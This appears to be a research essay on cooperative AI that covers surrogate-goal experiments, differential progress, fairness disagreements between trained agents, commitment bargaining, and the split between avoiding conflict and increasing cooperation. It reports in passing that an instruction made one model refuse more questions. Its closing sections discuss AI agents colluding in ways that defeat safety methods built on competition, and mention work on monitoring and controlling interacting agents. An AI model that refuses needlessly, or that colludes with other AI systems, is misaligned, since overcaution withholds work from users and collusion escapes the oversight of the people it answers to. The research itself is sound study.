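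Extra training gave the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and the written instruction did much worse. But an agent that cares about burning money might also start to do so when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this with 1,216 other scenarios, such as whether to stop an art installation that burns banknotes. These are the approximate changes in how often models acted to save the money:

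| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5, depending on the model |
| Instruction, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Extra training | About 9 |
| Instruction, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method therefore looks best overall. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, whereas the plain instruction made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions.

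The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but the conditions were artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues rewrote the instructions until the models' behaviour was varied enough to study. The models are also old, and GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that it produced usable answers for only 55 scenarios. Most importantly, the idea depends on a threatener noticing the surrogate goal, believing in it and switching targets, which the experiment could not test because no threatener took part.

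By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a short report on whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It was also building a benchmark of how well models reason about these improvements. In April its researchers had the informal impression that models were mostly poor at such reasoning, but models have improved a good deal since.

### Differential progress

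The Cooperative AI Foundation, which had close links with the Center on Long-Term Risk from early on, also continued the search for skills that favour cooperation. The Foundation's 2022 seminar announcement, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, lists Clifton as a research analyst at the Foundation and a researcher at the Center. By the end of 2021, the Center was working out what "differential progress" on cooperation would mean and hoped the Foundation could use the results in its benchmarks.

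Differential progress means advancing safer capabilities sooner than more dangerous ones. At the seminar, on 10 March 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin applied this idea to the Foundation's own work, arguing that it should favour skills that "robustly lead to improvements in social welfare" over those that are "dangerously dual-use". Their examples of dangerous skills were understanding others and making commitments, two of the four skills that *Open Problems* places at the centre of cooperation.

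Dafoe and colleagues had asked which skills were safest only as a follow-up to their hypothesis about cooperative skill in general, but Clifton and Martin wanted the answer to determine what the Foundation worked on. They said this would require a rigorous definition and measure of cooperative intelligence, and presented early work on both. The discussants were Zoe Cremer and José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on measuring the abilities of AI systems.

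An invented example shows why the measure is hard to design. Suppose better understanding of others adds 6 to total welfare in an ordinary negotiation but subtracts 8 when one side makes threats. A better way of verifying that goods have arrived adds 2 in a negotiation and has no effect when one side makes threats. Better understanding raises welfare on average only if negotiations make up more than 57% of all interactions. If they make up 90%, understanding adds 4.6 on average and verification adds 1.8, but only verification is robust, because it never lowers welfare. Insisting on robustness therefore means giving up more than half the expected benefit to guard against the 90% figure being wrong.

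That trade-off may be worthwhile if threats could be catastrophic, or if AI will make them more common. But tests can't measure robustness directly, because nobody can test a skill in every situation where people will use it. Researchers have to choose which situations to test, and a skill may look safe only because they left out cases involving cartels or blackmail.

### What the Foundation now teaches

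*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, takes a cautious view. It assigns Clifton's paragraph on the downsides of research and his discussion of commitment races, and treats commitment, understanding of others and punishment as dual-use. It adds *opponent shaping*, or influencing how another agent learns, to this list. An agent might use this to teach a rival to cooperate or to stop resisting.

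The Foundation extends the warning to "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others". It advises particular care with them until researchers are confident that they can align AI systems, because a misaligned system that can influence others is much more dangerous than one that can't. This goes further than *Open Problems*, in which Dafoe and colleagues hoped to find skills that mostly help cooperation. It also gives researchers a reason to delay some of the field's work until they are confident that they can align individual systems, a problem that Dafoe and colleagues placed largely outside the field.

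To explain differential progress, the Foundation compares the invention of fast cars with that of seat belts, where the earlier the belts come, the fewer people die. The comparison is less helpful for cooperation, because improving a seat belt doesn't make the car faster, while making an AI agent better at keeping promises may also make its threats more believable. The Foundation also points out that people might not have seen the need for seat belts before the first accidents.

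According to the course unit, the question of what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". Its practical advice is to consider the risks whenever choosing a research direction or deciding whether to publish, to lean towards caution because publication often can't be undone, and to consult colleagues who care about safety. This is reasonable, but it relies on judgment, whereas Clifton and Martin had wanted a measure. In one exercise, students look through the papers from the rest of the course for any that have no downside risks.

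## Whether avoiding conflict and increasing cooperation are different aims

Researchers need to know what a skill is for before they can decide whether it is safe to develop. Dafoe and colleagues wanted agents to improve their joint welfare, while Clifton wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation. How far these aims differ depends on the situation. Both documents use the same three small games, which are useful first cases for comparing the aims.

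### The games by joint payoff

Adding the two players' payoffs in Clifton's versions of the games gives these totals:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Stag Hunt | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2 | −3 | −4 |

In Chicken, the two players' payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome except the crash. Someone who wants the highest joint payoff would therefore rule out only the crash, as would someone who only wants to avoid conflict. Neither aim determines which player should swerve.

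In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt hares get 2 between them instead of the 6 they could get by hunting the stag together, but they don't attack each other or destroy anything. This failure matters a great deal to someone who wants more cooperation, but very little to someone who only wants to avoid conflict.

Missed gains from cooperation can be disastrous even without conflict. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide part of a service, which is only as good as the worse part. Each agent gets the quality of the service, from 0 to 7, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9 points. But either could get 10 by dropping to 6, and the other would then do better by dropping to 5. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0, so each agent gets 2 points and the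 people who rely on the service get nothing. Clifton's term "cooperation failure" is wider than "conflict" in the ordinary sense. It includes lasting social dilemmas, so it could cover this case if the situation went on for long enough.

The Prisoner's Dilemma falls in between. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so the total falls by 1. In an arms race, that loss is money spent on weapons. If we add 3 to every payoff, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and nobody falls below 0. This could describe two traders who send each other shoddy goods and still gain a little. The players have the same reasons to defect as before, but the failure now looks like a missed gain. A missed gain can also look like destruction. If each hunter's family needs 3 points of food to survive, two hunters who settle for hares face a famine.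 To say whether a failure destroys something, we have to know what the parties would have had without each other, and we can't learn that from the payoffs alone.

Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. If we multiply the second driver's payoffs in Chicken by ten, he has no reason to drive differently, but the outcome in which only he swerves now adds up to −9, so the crash is no longer the only bad outcome by total payoff. We don't need this assumption when one outcome is worse than another for both players. The crash is worse for both drivers than any other outcome, and hunting hares together is worse for both hunters than hunting the stag.

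### Several kinds of cooperation

The Stag Hunt has one clearly cooperative outcome, but other situations have several candidates. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with more than one good agreement, where each party prefers a different one. Dafoe and Clifton co-wrote the paper for the second workshop.

Their simplest example has the same payoffs as Torges's problem of the two friends and the concert. The friends get 4 and 1 from one concert, and 2 each from the other. One rule favours the first concert because its total is higher, and another favours the second because its payoffs are more equal. A third rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It favours tossing a coin to choose the concert, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared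 with 4 for either concert.

The rules also differ in whether they depend on comparing one person's points with another's. If we count the second friend's enjoyment in units half as large, one concert is worth 4 to the first friend and 2 to the second, the other is worth 2 and 4, and the totals are equal. Nash's rule still recommends the coin because it doesn't depend on that comparison.

Some outcomes are unreasonable under any impartial rule, meaning a rule that gives the same score when the players swap places. For example, no such rule favours an agreement that gives the players 1 and 11 over one that gives them 15 and 10. Aiming for "more cooperation" therefore excludes some outcomes, but a developer building a more cooperative agent may still have to choose between several reasonable ideas of fairness.

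### What happens when agents disagree about fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested how this choice affects agents that different developers have trained separately. Two of their four environments, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obviously cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

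The other two environments were a repeated version of the concert problem and a harder Coin Game. The harder game has two coins at a time. The players can collect the first coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the second. Their total payoff is highest if they always collect the first coin together, but an agent that dislikes inequality will sometimes let the disadvantaged player take the second coin.

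Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned to cooperate according to a rule of fairness that the researchers had chosen, and punished any cheating it detected. Other agents had no rule of fairness and used a learning method called LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

In the first two environments, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the concert problem, different LOLA runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet. The tit-for-tat agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that followed the same rule, and much worse with partners that followed a different one. These are their scores in the harder Coin Game, where 0 means complete failure and 1 is the best possible result by whichever rule rates the outcome more highly:

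| | Second agent wants the highest total | Second agent dislikes inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent wants the highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent dislikes inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Using different rules led to a very poor result in one arrangement (0.12) but did no harm in the other (0.92). This is probably because each agent's rule favours that agent in the first arrangement and the other agent in the second. Stastny and colleagues also found that agents in this game sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

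As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept either rule. Such an agent starts with one rule and picks a rule again at random if its partner seems to be following another reasonable one. It punishes only real cheating. Making one of the two agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one.

### The cost of being flexible

A flexible agent ends up following the rule of any partner that refuses to bend. In the concert problem, this gives the following payoffs, if we ignore the few evenings the friends miss while they adjust:

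| | Second friend insists on equality | Second friend is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend insists on the highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First friend is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 on average |

This is a game of Chicken. Each friend does best by insisting when the other is flexible and being flexible when the other insists, and they get nothing if both insist. Teaching agents to adapt to each other's norms turns a disagreement about fairness into a contest over which one adapts.

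Stastny and colleagues show that this problem can't be fully avoided. Suppose each friend follows a strategy from an equilibrium that suits their own rule. Then the first friend can't get more than 2. If she could get more by insisting on the highest total while the second friend played for equality, she would have a reason to abandon the equal outcome, and it wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second friend can't get more than 1. Agents that nobody can exploit therefore get at most 3 between them when their rules clash, compared with 4 or 5 when they agree. An agent that does better than this against every reasonable partner gives some partners a reason to exploit it.

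The experiments were simple. The agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often hide, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules. Still, the result is a problem for the view that "more cooperation" is a sufficient aim, because each agent was cooperative by its own standard.

Someone who only wants to avoid the breakdown has a clearer target, because both friends agree that 0 is the worst result, whichever concert each thinks is fair. But they still need a way to end up at the same concert, so the narrower aim doesn't resolve their disagreement.

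### Surrender also avoids conflict

A country can avoid war by always giving in, so if avoiding conflict were the only aim, the easiest way to achieve it would be to make one side surrender. Clifton comes close to a large-scale version of this idea when he discusses how power might be distributed. He writes that a world with a single dominant actor seems preferable at first sight, because there is less room for conflict once that actor is in charge, but he warns that the analysis is probably not so simple and asks which distributions of power are safest. Dafoe and colleagues, by contrast, place their hopes in widely shared cooperative skill.

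Clifton's definition of a *peaceful bargaining strategy* can rule out surrender. He defines it as a set of strategies, one for each party, that doesn't lead to destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that do. In his example of the disputed territory, war takes 3 from each side's payoff. The weaker country would still rather fight than surrender, so surrender doesn't meet the definition, but a 6–4 split does.

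If each side would lose 5 in the war, however, the weaker country prefers to surrender, and surrender passes the test. Paying a blackmailer also passes if the victim would lose even more by refusing. The definition protects each party only to the extent that it has a good alternative to a deal, and more destructive weapons make those alternatives worse.

Joint payoff also doesn't measure how gains are divided. If one country takes a territory worth 10 and the other gets nothing, the total is the same as after a 6–4 split. We need a rule about fair shares to object to the first outcome, and reasonable people disagree about such rules.

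### Careful commitments

Clifton's example of "careful commitments" shows how agents might find a peaceful strategy when both can bind themselves to threats. Two agents want a prize worth 1 to each. Each could commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, or make a milder commitment to carry it out only if the other rejects a particular split.

To judge whether the milder commitment is worthwhile, an agent needs to know what it would get without it. Suppose that two agents share a prize equally if neither commits to a threat, that an agent who alone commits gets all of it, and that each loses 4.5 if both commit. If the other agent commits 10% of the time, an agent that makes no threat gets 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45 on average. Committing to a threat gives it 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4.5, which is also 0.45. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to choose at random, committing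 10% of the time, and Clifton suggests that agents may reasonably treat the resulting 0.45 as what they would get without a deal. Any split that gives each of them more than 0.45 is then better for both than having no deal.

This answers the problem of surrender, since neither agent will accept 0, but it works only if the agents expect fairly little from making a threat. If each thought there was only a 2% chance that the other would commit, each would expect 0.89 from making a threat, and no split of a prize worth 1 could satisfy both. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since become more sceptical of such reasoning. According to its research page's summary of a 2026 post, several common ideas "are confused", including the assumption that bargaining agents play an equilibrium.

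The agents also have to choose the same split. If one holds out for 0.52 and the other for 0.5, both carry out their threats and each loses 4.5 in a dispute over 0.02. Clifton admits that this makes his mechanism "brittle" and suggests that agents could commit to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. A cruder remedy would be for each agent to demand a minimum share and set it a little low. Two agents who insist on only 0.47 each will never fight, though they may leave 0.06 of the prize unclaimed. That result should satisfy someone who wants to avoid conflict, but not someone who wants the most from cooperation.

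Sometimes no peaceful strategy exists. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about two sides that don't know each other's strength. A settlement that both will always accept has to give each side enough to satisfy it even when it is as strong as it could be. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong side wins half its wars against a strong opponent and 80% against a weak one. A strong side then expects to win 65% of the time, so two strong sides together expect 130% of the prize. They will both accept a settlement only if war would cost each of them at least 15% of the prize.

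Careful commitments make surrender unnecessary when agents can threaten each other about equally, agree on the odds, and have compatible ideas of a fair split. They help a party that cannot threaten anyone much less.

### How close the two groups were

The founders didn't treat avoiding conflict and increasing cooperation as competing aims. In March 2021 Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". He gave *Open Problems* and *ARCHES* as examples of work with motives other than reducing s-risks.

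In the same post he offered a reason to keep the narrower aim. Preventing only catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from cooperation. The logic is hard to dispute, but he saw that it doesn't settle what to study. Working on cooperation in general might be the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict, and preventing conflict between AI systems whose alignment has already failed could be harder than aligning them in the first place. He thought the narrow approach was worth trying partly because so few people had tried it.

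The research topics overlapped as well. Clifton was working on a method called *collaborative game specification*, which Rohin Shah summarised in his newsletter. Suppose someone has always rejected offers of less than $4 out of $10. She may be building a reputation, in which case she should accept $1 if nobody will hear of it. Or she may have committed herself to refusing unfair offers, in which case she will reject the $1 even then. Her past behaviour fits both explanations. Clifton proposed that agents first talk until they agree on a description of the game and then play an equilibrium of that game. Because each agent has a reason to lie about its view of the game, each must also walk away if the other's description is too different from its own. If this works, it could help both to prevent a war over a misjudged threat and to save an ordinary deal.

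The work on disagreement about fairness began among people connected with the Center. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, had described the problem before Dafoe joined them for the November 2021 version. The Center was the organisation most concerned with conflict, but it was helping to study the concert problem, a game in which failure means a missed evening out and nobody destroys anything.

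Dafoe and Clifton both later became trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also paid for part of the Center's research on spite. Shared authors and funding are weaker evidence than shared topics, because people can work together for different reasons. But these ties make it hard to describe the two groups as opposing schools.

More recent statements of purpose from the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation are closer still. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its research as how to "reduce conflict and promote cooperation", though the aim behind both is to reduce s-risks. The Foundation still aims to improve the cooperative intelligence of AI "for the benefit of all", but much of the work it now funds is meant to prevent harm. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) invited proposals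 on the risks of large populations of interacting agents, including ways to monitor and control them. The Foundation has also given a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala, to measure how capable AI systems are of coercion.

### Which differences change the research

Some problems matter for only one of the two aims. Two AI agents that provide a useless service without ever coming into conflict are a problem for someone who wants more cooperation, but a researcher worried about enormous suffering has little reason to study them. That researcher has more reason to study spite, which could make a conflict far worse even if it rarely starts one.

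The two aims also call for different tools. Reputation and tit-for-tat suit everyday trade because they depend on the parties meeting again. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a nuclear war is fought only once. For such cases they discuss disarmament, in which the parties take turns giving up dangerous options, each checking that the other has done so before going further. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophes should put more effort into methods like this, which change the game before it begins.

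The two aims also differ when it comes to collusion. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people sometimes don't want AI agents to cooperate, for example when the agents set prices for competing firms or when a safety method relies on AI systems competing with each other. Someone trying to improve the joint welfare of two sellers would help them form a cartel, while someone who only wanted to avoid conflict could ignore the collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation aims to benefit everyone, so it has to consider the customers too. At its 2026 summer school, Lewis Hammond recommended research on detecting and preventing collusion, according to the Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

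For much of the rest, the two aims differ in emphasis. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that a question such as when learning systems will come to cooperate is just as useful to someone who wants to prevent cooperation. Researchers with either aim would also want work on credible promises, on reading other agents correctly and on choosing between fair agreements. They might still judge the results differently. A bargaining method that raises the average payoff but very occasionally ends with a threat being carried out could look like a success to those trying to increase cooperation and a failure to those trying to avoid conflict.
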